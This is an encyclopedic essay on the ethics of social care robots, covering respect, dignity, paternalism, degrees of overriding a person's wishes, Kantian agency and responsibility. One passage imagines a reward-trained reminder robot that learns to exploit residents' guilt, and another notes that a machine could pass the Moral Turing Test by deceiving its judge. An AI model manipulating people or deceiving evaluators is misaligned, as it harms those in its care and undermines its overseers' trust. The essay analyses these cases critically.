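# Respect and override in social robots: whether a machine can be held to norms of respect, and when it may act against a person's wishes

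## Social robots, respect, and the ways a machine can go against a person's wishes

A social robot is a robot designed to deal with people in interpersonal ways, such as talking, reminding or keeping company. Two questions recur in the ethics of these machines. Can norms of respect and dignity bind a machine that follows rules, or only the people who build and deploy it? And should a robot ever refuse a person's instructions, report the person to someone else, or act against the person's choice? Both questions come up mostly in care. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed 43 publications on values in social robotics in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, and 24 of them dealt with healthcare.

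### What social robots do

A robot is usually defined as an embodied machine that uses sensors to detect its surroundings and actuators, such as motors, to respond to them in order to carry out a task. A social robot need not look human. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm, 2023) gives the example of Paro, one of the best-known social robots, which is shaped like a baby seal and responds when people handle it.

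ElliQ, a tabletop robot from Intuition Robotics, holds conversations and gives reminders about medicines and appointments. It can start a conversation without a command. By October 2026, older adults in thousands of American homes were using one, according to the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026). UTMB was then recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with the robot for about eight weeks. New York State has placed 900 ElliQ robots and more than 40,000 robot pets, according to CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*.

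Other robots move around. Hello Robot launched Stretch 4, a wheeled robot, in May 2026 at nearly $30,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026) describes one in the New Hampshire apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis. Brian has dementia, and the robot prompts him to exercise, eat lunch, drink water and take his medicine. It prompts him to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom. Brenda can now leave him with the robot while she buys groceries. The standard model also has a gripper that can fetch a water bottle and hold it out for a person to drink through a straw. Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?* describes a Shenzhen nursing home where a wheeled robot delivers necessities, folds clothes and chats with residents. Humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes, and one that fell could injure a frail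 person.

Nearly everything social robots do is talking, watching or fetching, and nobody built them to hold an adult back by force. The gentler ways of going against a person's wishes therefore already arise in homes, while the harsher ones remain mostly hypothetical.

### Respect and dignity

Modern thinking about respect owes a great deal to the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant. He held that persons, meaning beings with rational and autonomous wills, are ends in themselves, and that we must never treat them merely as means. The word "merely" allows a patient to use a nurse as a means by relying on the nurse's skill, but the patient would do wrong to act as though the nurse had no value beyond being useful to him.

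In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect, and most later writers have kept the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains appraisal respect as thinking well of someone's character or conduct. It comes in degrees, and people can lose it. Recognition respect, the kind at issue in the argument about robots, is giving some fact its due weight when deciding how to act. When the fact is that someone is a person, everyone has an equal claim to this respect, whatever their merits. A nurse may have no appraisal respect for a patient who bullies the staff and still owe that patient full recognition respect.

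Respect can also be a matter of conduct alone, as when drivers respect a speed limit, or it can be an attitude that conduct expresses. A teenager who looks down on adults may be polite to a friend's parents, without respecting them, because she wants to borrow the car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whoever respects something is typically a conscious, rational being who can be held responsible for failing to do so, although laws and institutions can also express respect, as a ban on torture does. A robot can clearly behave respectfully, but people disagree about whether respect requires anything more and whether a machine could ever have it.

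Philosophers also disagree about what respect requires. Some hold that we should not interfere with people's efforts to make their own decisions. Others add duties to help, which may include protecting people from decisions that would harm them. These two views can recommend opposite actions when someone is about to injure themselves. Even well-meant help can be disrespectful. Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues (2022), in *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems*, mention a passer-by who guides a visually impaired person without asking. The act is considerate, but it is disrespectful because it leaves the person with less control over where they are going.

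"Dignity" used to mean rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the word had no stable use for a worth that all people share until about 1830 to 1850. By 1948 it was in the first sentence of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Writers on care now use it in two senses, which *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care* (Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen, 2019) separates. In the first sense, dignity is an equal moral standing that nobody can lose, however badly they behave or are treated. The paper bases its norms for robots on this standing. In the second sense, dignity is the degree to which a person's own conduct, treatment by others and living conditions fit that standing, so it can vary. A resident whom staff leave for hours in wet clothes loses some of her dignity in the second sense but none in the first.

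### Moral agents, autonomy and paternalism

Machine ethics is the study of how machines can be made to act in morally acceptable ways, and whether anyone should try. James Moor, one of its early theorists, distinguished explicit ethical agents from full ethical agents. Explicit ethical agents are machines that can work through a moral decision. Full ethical agents can also do this, but they have consciousness, intentionality and free will as well. A moral agent, in the broadest sense, is a being whose actions can be right or wrong, but there is disagreement about what a being needs to qualify. Laitinen and colleagues reserve the term for beings that can literally have duties, and so can be blamed for breaking them. Others consider only conduct and its effects.

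Autonomy, in its traditional sense, is self-government. Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, breaks it down into understanding the relevant information, reflecting on it critically and making one's own decision. Coercion, manipulation and a lack of information damage autonomy. Liedo herself favours a relational account, in which the people and conditions around someone can strengthen or weaken their autonomy, so leaving a person alone does not guarantee that it is safe.

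Paternalism is, roughly, interfering with people against their will for their own good. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. In his version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, X acts paternalistically towards Y, by doing or omitting something, when three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does it without Y's consent.
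3. X does it only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare (or keep it from declining), or in some other way promote Y's interests, values or good.

The second condition is broader than the rough version because it also covers people who have no idea what is happening to them, and so have neither consented nor objected. Most of the argument about robots concerns the simpler case where the person has said no. The third condition excludes interference for the sake of other people, so a robot that stopped a man from hitting his neighbour would not be acting paternalistically. It also refers to a belief, which is awkward when X is a machine. Perhaps the relevant belief is the designer's.

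Paternalists differ in how far they would go. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge, with nobody able to warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold the man back only until they found out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even if he knows. Paternalists also differ over whether to correct only people's mistakes about facts or their values too. Weak paternalists interfere only when people have chosen means that will defeat their own ends, like a man who jumps from a window because he expects to float. Strong paternalists also interfere when they think the ends themselves are mistaken.

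### Five degrees of interference

A robot can go against a person's wishes more or less forcefully.

| Degree | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading or nudging | Argues, reminds, or presents a choice so that one option becomes likelier | Keeps suggesting a glass of water to someone who has declined one |
| Refusing | Declines to carry out an instruction | Does not fetch the cigarettes |
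| Reporting | Tells another person | Messages a daughter about a missed dose |
| Blocking | Prevents the person from doing something | Keeps the front door locked at night |
| Compelling | Makes the person do something | Drives a wheelchair to the dinner table while its user objects |

The term "nudge" comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who apply it to any way of arranging a choice that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or greatly changing the economic incentives. Sunstein includes reminders and warnings. By that definition, ElliQ and Stretch nudge people every day. This usually goes against nobody's wishes, since people ask for the reminders, but they can change their minds. Sanborn (2025), in *UNH dementia care robot enters home testing*, reported on a participant in a New Hampshire pilot who was at first interested in a daily reminder to wear the right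 shoes for his walk but later found it intrusive. He already knew he could manage, and the prompting had begun to affect his sense of independence. Nudging can also become manipulation, which Abbo and colleagues list among the concerns in the literature, along with the possibility that a robot might lie.

Reporting is already a product feature. Care companions typically track doses and alert a caregiver if the user misses one, according to WTOP's *AI Care Companions for Seniors* (2026). In another household in the New Hampshire pilot, the family needed an alert because the husband, who had a healing hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. A report does not stop a person from doing anything, at least until somebody acts on it, but the person might still mind it more than a locked cupboard. The five degrees are ordered roughly from more to less room for the person to act as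 they like, not by how wrong each one is.

It is also unclear what counts as blocking. Dworkin describes a wife who hides her sleeping pills because her husband may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but Dworkin leaves open whether she limits his liberty or autonomy. Compelling someone by physical force, or by threatening it, clearly does.

### Why refusal and override need separate arguments

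A bartender may stop serving a customer without having any right to take the glass out of his hand. Refusal withholds help and leaves the other person to act without it. Defending a robot's refusal requires showing that the robot need not take part, but defending the harsher degrees requires a stronger argument that it may interfere with what the person does. Conversely, proving that no robot may ever restrain a competent adult does not prove that a robot must do whatever the adult says.

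Some refusals are still open to objection. Dworkin gives another example, in which a father doubts that one of his children can handle money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so there seems to be no interference with liberty. The owner of a robot, or a patient whose health service supplied one, presumably has a better claim to its help than the child had to the money. The person's dependence on the robot also matters, because if a man cannot leave his bed, a robot that will not bring him something comes close to preventing him from having it.

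Writers in this field use "override" in two opposite ways. Some mean that a human forces through an instruction the robot has refused, and others mean that a robot acts against a person's choice. "Countermand" is a better word for the first, which leaves "override" for the second. Blocking or compelling a person is an override, and so is reporting a matter the person has chosen to keep private. Merely declining to help is not an override, and neither is persuasion, which leaves the choice with the person.

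### Three cases

A care robot offers a competent patient her pill at the usual hour, and she refuses it. She understands what the pill is for and what may happen if she skips it, she has thought it over, and the main risk is to her own health. She has given the robot no instruction that it could refuse, but it could remind her again in an hour, try to change her mind or notify her doctor. It could even slip the drug into her food.

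A man with alcoholism tells his care robot to bring him a drink. Researchers have polled the public on a version of this case. The robot could bring the drink, refuse, try to talk him out of it, call a relative or lock the cabinet. The man knows what alcohol does to him, but because of his addiction, it is uncertain how freely he is choosing. It could also matter whether he once asked for help staying sober, whether he owns the robot, and whether he could walk to the cabinet himself.

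A blind pedestrian at a kerb orders a guide robot forward, into the path of a car. The pedestrian wants to cross the road alive and does not know the car is there, and the robot has time for a brief warning at most. If the robot stays put, it will probably also hold back the person gripping its handle, so refusing the order is almost the same as blocking the person. The driver is also in danger, so the pedestrian's own good is not the only possible reason for stopping, but the robot may be wrong about the car.

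## The view that only people can respect, so the duty falls on those who build the robot

Suppose a patient refuses her pill, and the care robot accepts her answer, offers to come back at noon and leaves. A nurse who did the same would have respected her. Some philosophers deny that the robot respected her, because they think respect involves an attitude that no robot can have. They still think there are limits on how robots may treat people, because whoever decided how the robot would respond to a refusal owed the patient respect.

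### Babushkina's account of a respectful robot

A companion or carer is a partner in a relationship, and when the partner is human, each side expects certain things of the other, including respect. Babushkina (2022), in *What does it mean for a robot to be respectful?*, asks what becomes of that expectation when a robot takes over the role. The argument has three steps:

1. To respect a person is to be committed to the core values that make someone a person. Babushkina lists five: intellect, the rationality of reactive attitudes, autonomy, personal integrity and trust in expertise.
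2. A robot cannot hold such a commitment, so it cannot respect anyone.
3. A robot can still be respectful. It is so if and only if its interactions with people reflect the respectful attitude of the humans involved in its design and operation.

Reactive attitudes are responses, such as resentment and gratitude, to the goodwill or ill will of others. Respecting the rationality of these attitudes presumably means treating a resident's anger at being woken as possibly justified, not just as agitation to calm.

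The argument depends mostly on its second step. A nurse who is committed to her patients' privacy knocks even when she is tired and nobody would notice. She is ashamed if she forgets, and she would object if the hospital told her to stop. A robot knocks because it is set to. If a technician changed the setting, the robot would enter without knocking, and it would not have broken any commitment. Someone who expects future machines to have values of their own could reject the second step for those machines and still accept it for a tabletop companion like ElliQ.

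The third step requires that principles govern what the robot does, and that these principles reflect the respect for persons held by those who design, deploy and professionally use it. A rule that the robot must knock can express respect, as a law can, if an engineer wrote it because residents have a right to decide who comes in. Goodwill alone is not enough, because engineers who care deeply about old people might still build a robot that calls every resident "sweetie".

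To establish that a robot is respectful in this sense, an inspector would need to know more than how it behaves. She would also need to know why the company chose those rules and how the nursing home uses the robot, since a home could use a carefully designed robot's camera to spy on people.

The distance between designers and patients causes a further difficulty. Laitinen and colleagues distinguish robots that deliver care themselves from robots that a nurse operates remotely. They cite a pilot study in which nurses used a telepresence robot with a stethoscope to check on older adults. The adults felt as if the nurse was present, but the nurses were frustrated that they could not touch their patients. Any respect the patients received came from the nurse, who was responding to the particular person on the screen. The designers of a robot that runs by itself do not know the patient. They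 can respect patients in general, which is probably enough for a rule about knocking, but that respect is less substantial than a nurse's respect for someone she knows.

### Norms for robots that have no duties

Laitinen and colleagues derive norms for robots without asking what the designers feel, by distinguishing two kinds of norm. An ought-to-do norm is a duty, and it applies only to agents capable of having duties. An ought-to-be norm is a standard that a thing should meet. A clock ought to show the time reliably and a chair ought not to collapse under a person's weight, but no one thinks a slow clock has neglected a duty. These standards do create duties for people. Clockmakers ought to make clocks that work, salespeople should warn customers about unreliable ones, and two people who arrange to meet should tell each other if their clocks run badly.

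For care robots, the standard comes from dignity in the sense of the equal moral standing that nobody can lose. This standing gives moral agents duties concerning three aspects of a person: needs, agency and inner life. For each aspect, they have a negative duty to refrain from something and a positive duty to help. If robots are moral agents, they literally have these duties. If not, people ought to build them to function as if they did, and the duties become ought-to-be norms.

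| Aspect of the person | Negative norm | Positive norm | Ways a care robot could fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs and vulnerability | Do not harm | Meet needs and protect the vulnerable | Drops a man while lifting him; does not respond when he asks for water |
| Agency | Do not block people's autonomous agency | Aid and support it | Stops him from going into the garden; gives him no help with the door |
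| Inner life | Do not block people's thinking and experience | Support them as thinkers and subjects of experience | Misleads him about his illness; never leaves him time to finish a sentence |

Laitinen and colleagues call a breach of a negative duty a "violation" of dignity and a breach of a positive duty "neglect". A robot could most easily avoid violations by doing nothing, but it could still neglect someone. People depend on one another, and leaving a person alone when they need help or company is typically an affront to their dignity.

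The norms can conflict. When the patient refuses her pill, her health is a reason to press her and her agency is a reason not to. Laitinen and colleagues warn that carers can allow too much risk or impose too much safety. Their list identifies what matters about the patient, but it does not rank the norms or settle how hard the robot may push.

Laitinen and colleagues accept that a robot can violate the claims of dignity, in the sense that it can cause a severe harm that would be a breach of duty if a moral agent had caused it. A robot that crushes a man's hand does not act wrongly unless it is a moral agent. A tree that falls on him does not act wrongly either, and it would be odd to say that it failed to respect him. But the robot, unlike the tree, is an artefact that ought to be such that it does not crush people's hands. The man can therefore truthfully say that his treatment was incompatible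 with his dignity, without supposing that the robot had anything against him.

Robots can also affect dignity in the second sense, the degree to which someone's life fits that standing. A robot can clearly improve a woman's living conditions and help her do things for herself, such as getting to the bathroom alone. Whether a robot's attention can count as recognition by another is more controversial. Laitinen and colleagues doubt it, because caring about someone requires empathy, and they don't expect robots to have empathy in the foreseeable future. They conclude that care from robots alone amounts to neglect. This conclusion is less severe for people with plenty of human contact at other times. A man whose friends visit every afternoon may lose little when a robot brings his lunch.

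Sometimes it may help that a robot has no attitudes. People normally wash and use the toilet alone, and they may feel that they lose some dignity when another person is present. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) argue in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* that people could find a robot's help less intrusive, since they would be using a tool. Felber and colleagues would leave meals, hairdressing and medical examinations to human carers, because company matters there. Their view of how people would feel is a plausible guess, but no trial supports it. A camera that sent pictures from the bathroom to a company would again expose people to a human onlooker.

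### Why Kantians doubt that a machine can give itself the moral law

Kant's ethics offers the best-developed reason for denying that a programmed robot could have duties of its own. Kant thought that a moral agent must be autonomous, in the strict sense of giving itself the law it obeys. An agent whose principles come from elsewhere, such as an appetite or another person's command, is heteronomous. The law is the categorical imperative, whose first formulation requires people to act only on a maxim, or personal principle of action, that they could at the same time will to become a universal law.

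This looks like a procedure that a computer could run. Powers (2011), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, explored three ways to build such a machine. The simplest deduces what to do directly from the facts and checks for consistency. The second uses commonsense reasoning, in which the machine can withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. The third resembles belief revision, which means adjusting a whole set of beliefs to accommodate a new one. Powers aimed for a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation, which did not require the machine to have a will like ours, and remarked that many humans may do no better.

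Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, has since worked out a logic for testing maxims. Karli wants money to travel and considers getting it from her friend Jan with a false promise to repay. The logic represents her maxim as an action done for a purpose. It then replaces Karli and Jan with variables, which produces a universal law:

∀a₁ [Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))]

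Under this law, everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody. The maxim is permissible if and only if the action would still achieve its purpose in a world with that law. In such a world Jan would not believe Karli, so the promise would get her no money, and the maxim is impermissible. The program needs background facts about promises and money, but nobody has to tell it that lying is wrong. The same test would probably forbid a robot to tell a patient that her heart drug is a vitamin, because if every carer who wanted patients to take their medicine lied in this way, patients would stop believing them.

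A robot that passed every such test could still fall short of Kant's standard. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, use Kant's example of a merchant who charges a child the same price as anyone else because honest dealing is good for business. He conforms to duty without acting from it. A robot's good conduct also conforms to duty, but it comes from the programmer's command. Sanwoolu (2025) adds that AI systems lack both freedoms Kant required. They cannot depart from what their code and training data determine, and they do not legislate moral principles for themselves.

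Powers regarded the automatic link between a machine's conclusion and its action as an advantage, because it removes weakness of will. Yet Kant thought that "ought" applies only to beings who might disobey, and so not to a perfectly good will, which could not act otherwise. The reliability that a nursing home wants from a robot is therefore one reason the robot does not qualify as a Kantian agent. Olson's logic also includes a rule that whoever wills something is alive. Taken literally, this rule would prevent a robot from having maxims, even if it could use the logic to judge ours.

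One objection to the Kantian case is that humans did not choose their genes or upbringing either, and many philosophers think an action can be free even though it has prior causes. The Kantian can reply that people are able to step back from what they were taught and ask whether it is right. That reply was easier to give when robots followed short lists of written rules. A current language model can write a well-reasoned criticism of its own instructions, so the Kantian now has to explain why this does not count as stepping back. Perhaps the model never acts *because* it has judged a principle valid, but this does not follow merely from the fact that somebody built it.

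Sanwoolu grants that AI cannot be a Kantian agent but thinks Kant's universal law test is still useful for it. If banking software overpays a customer, we can say it performed incorrectly and take the consequences seriously without blaming it. Similarly, developers could use the test to decide which maxims should govern a robot. This is close to the ought-to-be analysis, with Kant's law as the standard.

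The philosopher Ryan Tonkens raised a different objection in 2009, which White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents as a dilemma. If engineers fail to build a genuinely Kantian machine, they have a device that will always need human direction. If they succeed, they have created a being with dignity in order to use it, and so have treated it merely as a means, which Kant's ethics forbids. The machine would also deserve rights and an equal place in the moral community, which Tonkens assumed machine ethicists did not want to grant. It would also have to be able to act wrongly, but they wanted a robot that never did.

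White replies that we ought to create fully autonomous machines, and must give rights to the right kinds of them. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means leaves room for part of this reply. Parents may have a child partly in the hope of help on the farm, and they do no wrong if they also value the child for its own sake. But a company that built a Kantian agent to fetch pills, sold it and switched it off when a newer model arrived would have no such defence. Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, hold that robots could not meet Kant's standards for moral agency, and that preventing them from becoming moral agents is permissible because the intention accords with respect for human life and its rational nature. Tonkens's dilemma gives no reason to expect a robot with duties in a nursing home, since a robot there either has no duties or should not have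 been put to work there.

### A well-behaved robot from an indifferent company

Two nursing homes could have robots that run identical software and that knock, wait for an answer and accept a refusal. The engineers at one company might have written these rules because they thought residents had a right to such treatment, while the other company copied them because a consultant said that polite robots sell. By Babushkina's definition, the first robot is respectful, but the second is not if its operators are as indifferent as the company that made it. A resident could live with either robot for years without noticing a difference, so it is hard to say what the second home's residents lack.

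One answer is that we already distinguish between people who only act respectfully and people who also care. If a man learned that a friend of ten years had been taking money to visit him, he would feel he had lost something, even though every visit had been pleasant. Those who think respectful conduct is enough will say that a robot is different because nobody expected it to care.

There is a more practical reply, which I think is stronger. The indifferent company behaves well only because a consultant advised it to, so it could change its robots overnight with a software update if it found that pushier ones sold better. Engineers who think residents have a right to refuse have a reason to keep the rule even when it becomes expensive. Residents therefore have good reason to care about the makers' attitude, even if they never see any sign of it.

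This reply makes the attitude valuable as a safeguard. If the indifferent company went bankrupt and nobody could ever alter its robots again, the safeguard would no longer matter, and the two homes would differ only in the history of their robots' code. Babushkina could still call one robot respectful and the other not, but the distinction would matter less. The ought-to-be analysis seems to describe this case better. On that analysis, the two robots meet the same norms to the same extent, and the indifference is a fault in the company, whose robot is as it ought to be.

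### Conduct that no designer chose

Companies now train many systems instead of writing out their rules. Suppose a company trains a reminder robot by rewarding it whenever a resident takes a pill on time. The robot learns that residents comply sooner if it mentions how worried their children will be. The remark plays on residents' guilt, but it does not reflect anyone's contempt, because nobody at the company wanted it or knew about it. Another robot might learn to wait for people who speak slowly, because interrupting them made conversations fail. This patience is good and seems respectful, but it did not come from any designer's respect.

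The best defence of Babushkina's account is that designers still make the choices that matter, including what to reward, what to test and when to release the product. A company that rewards the robot when a resident swallows a pill, but not when it accepts a refusal, has already treated the resident's decision as an obstacle. A team that respected residents would also have listened to how the robot talked to them, and would have removed the remarks about worried children but kept the robot's patient manner. When a team notices a learned habit and keeps it for the residents' sake, the habit does reflect the team's attitude, however it arose. White compares engineers to parents, who may be liable for a child's misbehaviour, and points out that engineers plan the robots they make.

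However, even a careful team cannot test for every situation a robot will meet in thousands of homes, and the robot's behavior in unforeseen situations may not reflect anyone's attitude in any useful sense. An ought-to-be norm still applies. A clock that runs slow because damp got into it is not as it ought to be, even if the clockmaker was blameless. Similarly, a robot that plays on people's guilt falls short however it came to do so, but the norm does not settle who, if anyone, should answer for it.

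### Who answers for a disrespectful robot

Laitinen and colleagues hold that if the robot is not a moral agent, its manufacturers, sellers, owners, trainers and users share responsibility in different ways, along with legislators and the voters who choose them. An engineer might be responsible for a training reward that led the robot to exploit people's guilt, and a nursing home might be responsible for ignoring complaints about that behavior.

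In practice, the people who build a robot may each blame someone else. Nyholm describes a care robot that gives an older woman bad advice about what to wear for the weather, and she falls ill as a result. When someone complains, the company cites small print in which it denies all blame and tells customers to use the robot at their own risk. Nyholm sees a choice between rethinking moral responsibility to include artificial agents and limiting the roles robots may take in people's relationships.

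Small print is a fairly easy problem, since a company cannot escape moral blame by disclaiming it. A harder problem is the "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. We normally blame people only for what they could have foreseen or controlled, and the makers and users of a machine that learns may be unable to foresee or control what it will do. If the machine cannot be to blame either, nobody is. This objection is especially serious for the view that only people can respect, because that view already rules out blaming the robot.

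Part of the gap in responsibility closes because people can foresee that an unpredictable machine might do harm, just as someone who keeps a tiger in the garden can foresee that it might bite without knowing when. Putting such a machine in a frail person's bedroom is a choice, and people can be to blame for making it without adequate tests or a way for residents to complain. How much of the gap this closes depends on how risky the robot was. No one is to blame in this way for a rare insult from a machine that a conscientious company tested thoroughly and had good reason to release.

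In those cases, it helps to separate blame from other kinds of responsibility. A company can owe a resident an apology, compensation and a corrected robot even if it did nothing wrong, much as many legal systems make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence. Laitinen and colleagues call the sharing of responsibility a practical challenge for how these social practices develop. A nursing home could address much of it in advance by specifying in the contract who will hear complaints, who will pay and who must change the software.

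A resident who feels insulted may still want somebody to resent, which a compensation scheme does not provide. *Who is responsible?* (2025) also argues that our common practices of blame cannot capture every aspect of robot errors. One response would be to give the machine a share of the responsibility. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers societies that attribute aspects of personhood to AI systems, which would then bear responsibilities of their own. For anyone who thinks that only people can respect, the danger is that a company could pass the blame to a robot that cannot pay compensation or feel shame. The company would then no longer need small print to avoid responsibility.

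## The view that respectful conduct is enough

On the behaviourist conception of moral agency, whether something is a moral agent depends on what it does and the effects of its actions, not on whether it has an inner life. If a care robot keeps talking over a resident, she will probably say that it is rude, and on this view she may be literally right. If only people can respect or disrespect anyone, she is speaking loosely, and her real complaint is about an engineer or a nursing home.

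### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, developed the best-known version, which they call "mind-less morality". They set three conditions for being an agent. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, as a robot does when it stops because a resident has held up her hand. It must be autonomous, which here means only that it can change its state without a stimulus, as the robot does when it sets off at ten to look in on her though nobody has called it. And it must be adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes. The robot adapts if it starts coming at eleven after she complains for a week.

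Whether a machine meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer takes into account. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes around 1960 to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position in the game and held coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose each move. After a defeat he removed the beads that had led to it, and after a win he added more beads of the same colours. Someone who watches a single game sees no learning. Over a tournament, an observer sees Menace improve, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. If the observer can also look into the boxes, they see a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, and at that level Menace is not an agent.

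Like the person watching the tournament, a resident sees the robot's behaviour and notices that it has learned not to call her "dear". An engineer may see only an unchanging program that reads a stored note before each reply. Floridi and Sanders think the user's level of abstraction is the appropriate one for most modern software, because users cannot see the code.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to distinguish human moral agents from computers. One obvious difference is that a company can open up its robot and read the rules, while nobody can do this to a nurse, though this may only reflect how little we know about brains. If a complete neuroscience showed that a nurse's learning also follows fixed rules, she would fail the adaptability condition at that level, but we would not conclude that she had never been an agent.

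Floridi and Sanders hold that any agent that can cause moral good or evil is a moral agent. They imagine two agents in a hospital, H and W, that both monitor patients, make flexible decisions and revise their methods when a treatment fails. H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is human and the other is a machine, but the reader isn't told which. Anyone who would call both moral agents before learning which is the machine needs a reason to change their mind afterwards.

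On this account, a moral agent is good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. For software, the threshold can be a number. An email filter might be good as long as the percentage of messages it misdirects stays within a limit people have agreed on. A nursing home could similarly limit how often a robot may interrupt residents, but whether the robot takes them seriously would be much harder to express as a number.

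### How a robot could literally treat someone with disrespect

Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility, and they do not think anyone should scold a robot. An agent is accountable for something good or evil if it is the source of it, and responsible only if it also had the relevant intentions or other mental states. Oedipus was accountable for his father's death because he killed him, but he was not responsible because he had tried to avoid doing so. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried climber is likewise accountable for something good, even though the dog is playing a game.

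A robot that ignores a woman's refusal and keeps pushing a spoon at her mouth can therefore be the source of an evil. It does not follow that the robot literally treated her with disrespect. If disrespect is by definition an attitude, such as contempt, a mindless robot cannot disrespect her, even if it hurts or humiliates her. It can literally treat her with disrespect only if doing so is a way of acting, like stepping on someone's foot, whatever the attitude behind it. Ordinary usage gives some support to this second reading. A waiter who serves a table of white customers before a black family who arrived first has treated the family with disrespect, even if he did it without thinking and would be horrified to realise it.

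### The Moral Turing Test

If respectful conduct is enough, there should be a way to test for it. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the Moral Turing Test, adapting Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. A judge discusses morality with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Because a machine could give itself away by being too good, the three also considered a comparative version, in which the judge says which of the two is morally better and the machine passes if the judge does not rate it worse.

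Researchers later tried a modified version of the test on 299 American adults, using GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When participants did not know the source of each moral evaluation, they rated the model's as better than the humans' on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. When they were asked to guess the source, they did better than chance. GPT-4 did well on the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers were too good to seem human. However, the experiment covered only written opinions, and a robot that writes well about consent could still enter the bathroom while a resident is bathing.

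Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to basing any such test on imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge, or despite reasoning badly in ways the conversation does not expose. They would rather verify a system designed to be transparent, with its norms and decisions represented explicitly. Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, but a behaviourist could give it up without giving up the theory. A judge sees only a small sample of a robot's conduct, and inspecting how the robot makes decisions may be a better guide to the rest. But inspection is hardest for robots that run on language models, since their norms are not written out in the program.

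### Devices that show respect without having it

The idea that devices should respect their users goes back to *Respectful Things*, a paper on smart home devices by Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues. It dates from 2018 but appeared as a preprint only in June 2026. Van Kleek and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that only people can *have* respect for someone. But they argue that a device can *show* respect by acting in ways that would normally be signs of it, and they see no functional difference between its behaviour and that of something with real respect. They also observe that devices can be obtuse and intrusive, and that owners get rid of such devices.

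Babushkina's respectful robot also has no respect of its own, but it must reflect the respect of the people behind it. Van Kleek and colleagues, who describe four kinds of respect that a device might show, do not require this.

*Directive respect* means complying with people's rules and requests in the spirit they intended. It requires a device to follow its settings and to provide settings for whatever a user might object to. A robot with a camera that nobody can switch off falls short even if it obeys every command it accepts. Van Kleek and colleagues go further and propose that devices act on values users have never stated, for instance by sending less data to the manufacturer if the user seems to care about privacy.

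*Obstacle respect* is regard for something because it could get in our way, like a sailor's respect for a storm. A company that earns money from its customers' data shows them this kind of respect when it treats them well enough to keep them. Van Kleek and colleagues accept that commercial devices will have such motives, but they want companies to make the exchange explicit before anyone lets the device into their home.

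*Recognition respect* has a narrower meaning here than in Darwall's work. It requires a device to work out social boundaries for itself and adjust its behaviour without instruction. For example, it should not read out its owner's calendar to a visitor. Since the device will at first lack information about whom the owner trusts, it should begin by sharing little and gradually share more. It also has to deal with people who don't own it. If a family's device ignores a fellow tenant who tells it to stop playing loud music, it denies the tenant an equal right to the common room.

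*Care respect* means supporting someone's wellbeing for their own sake. A device that shows care respect might put a person's long-term goals ahead of what they want now, and would give no weight to any interests of its own or of its maker.

Directive respect and care respect conflict whenever people ask for something that is bad for them. When the man with alcoholism tells his robot to bring him a drink, directive respect favours bringing it and care respect favours leaving it in the cupboard. Van Kleek and colleagues hold that care should ultimately give way to a person's ability to understand and influence their own circumstances. The robot could still tell the man how much he has drunk this week, which would help him understand his circumstances in a way that hiding the bottle would not.

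Some of their own suggestions fit badly with this ranking. For example, they imagine a device that paraphrases upsetting messages to spare its user distress. A woman who reads a softened version of her son's angry letter knows less about her own life than if she had read the original. If understanding takes priority over care, the device should at least tell her that it has changed the wording and let her see what he wrote.

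### Respect in the interaction itself

Seymour and colleagues (2022) collected fourteen philosophical perspectives on respect and applied them to every stage of an AI system's life, from the choice of data onwards. In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) think so broad a notion does not settle how to weigh different kinds of respect or why a given kind of treatment is wrong. They use only recognition respect, the kind everyone is owed, and define it by behaviour. On their account, treating people with respect means acting towards them in a way that suggests appropriate regard for their humanity.

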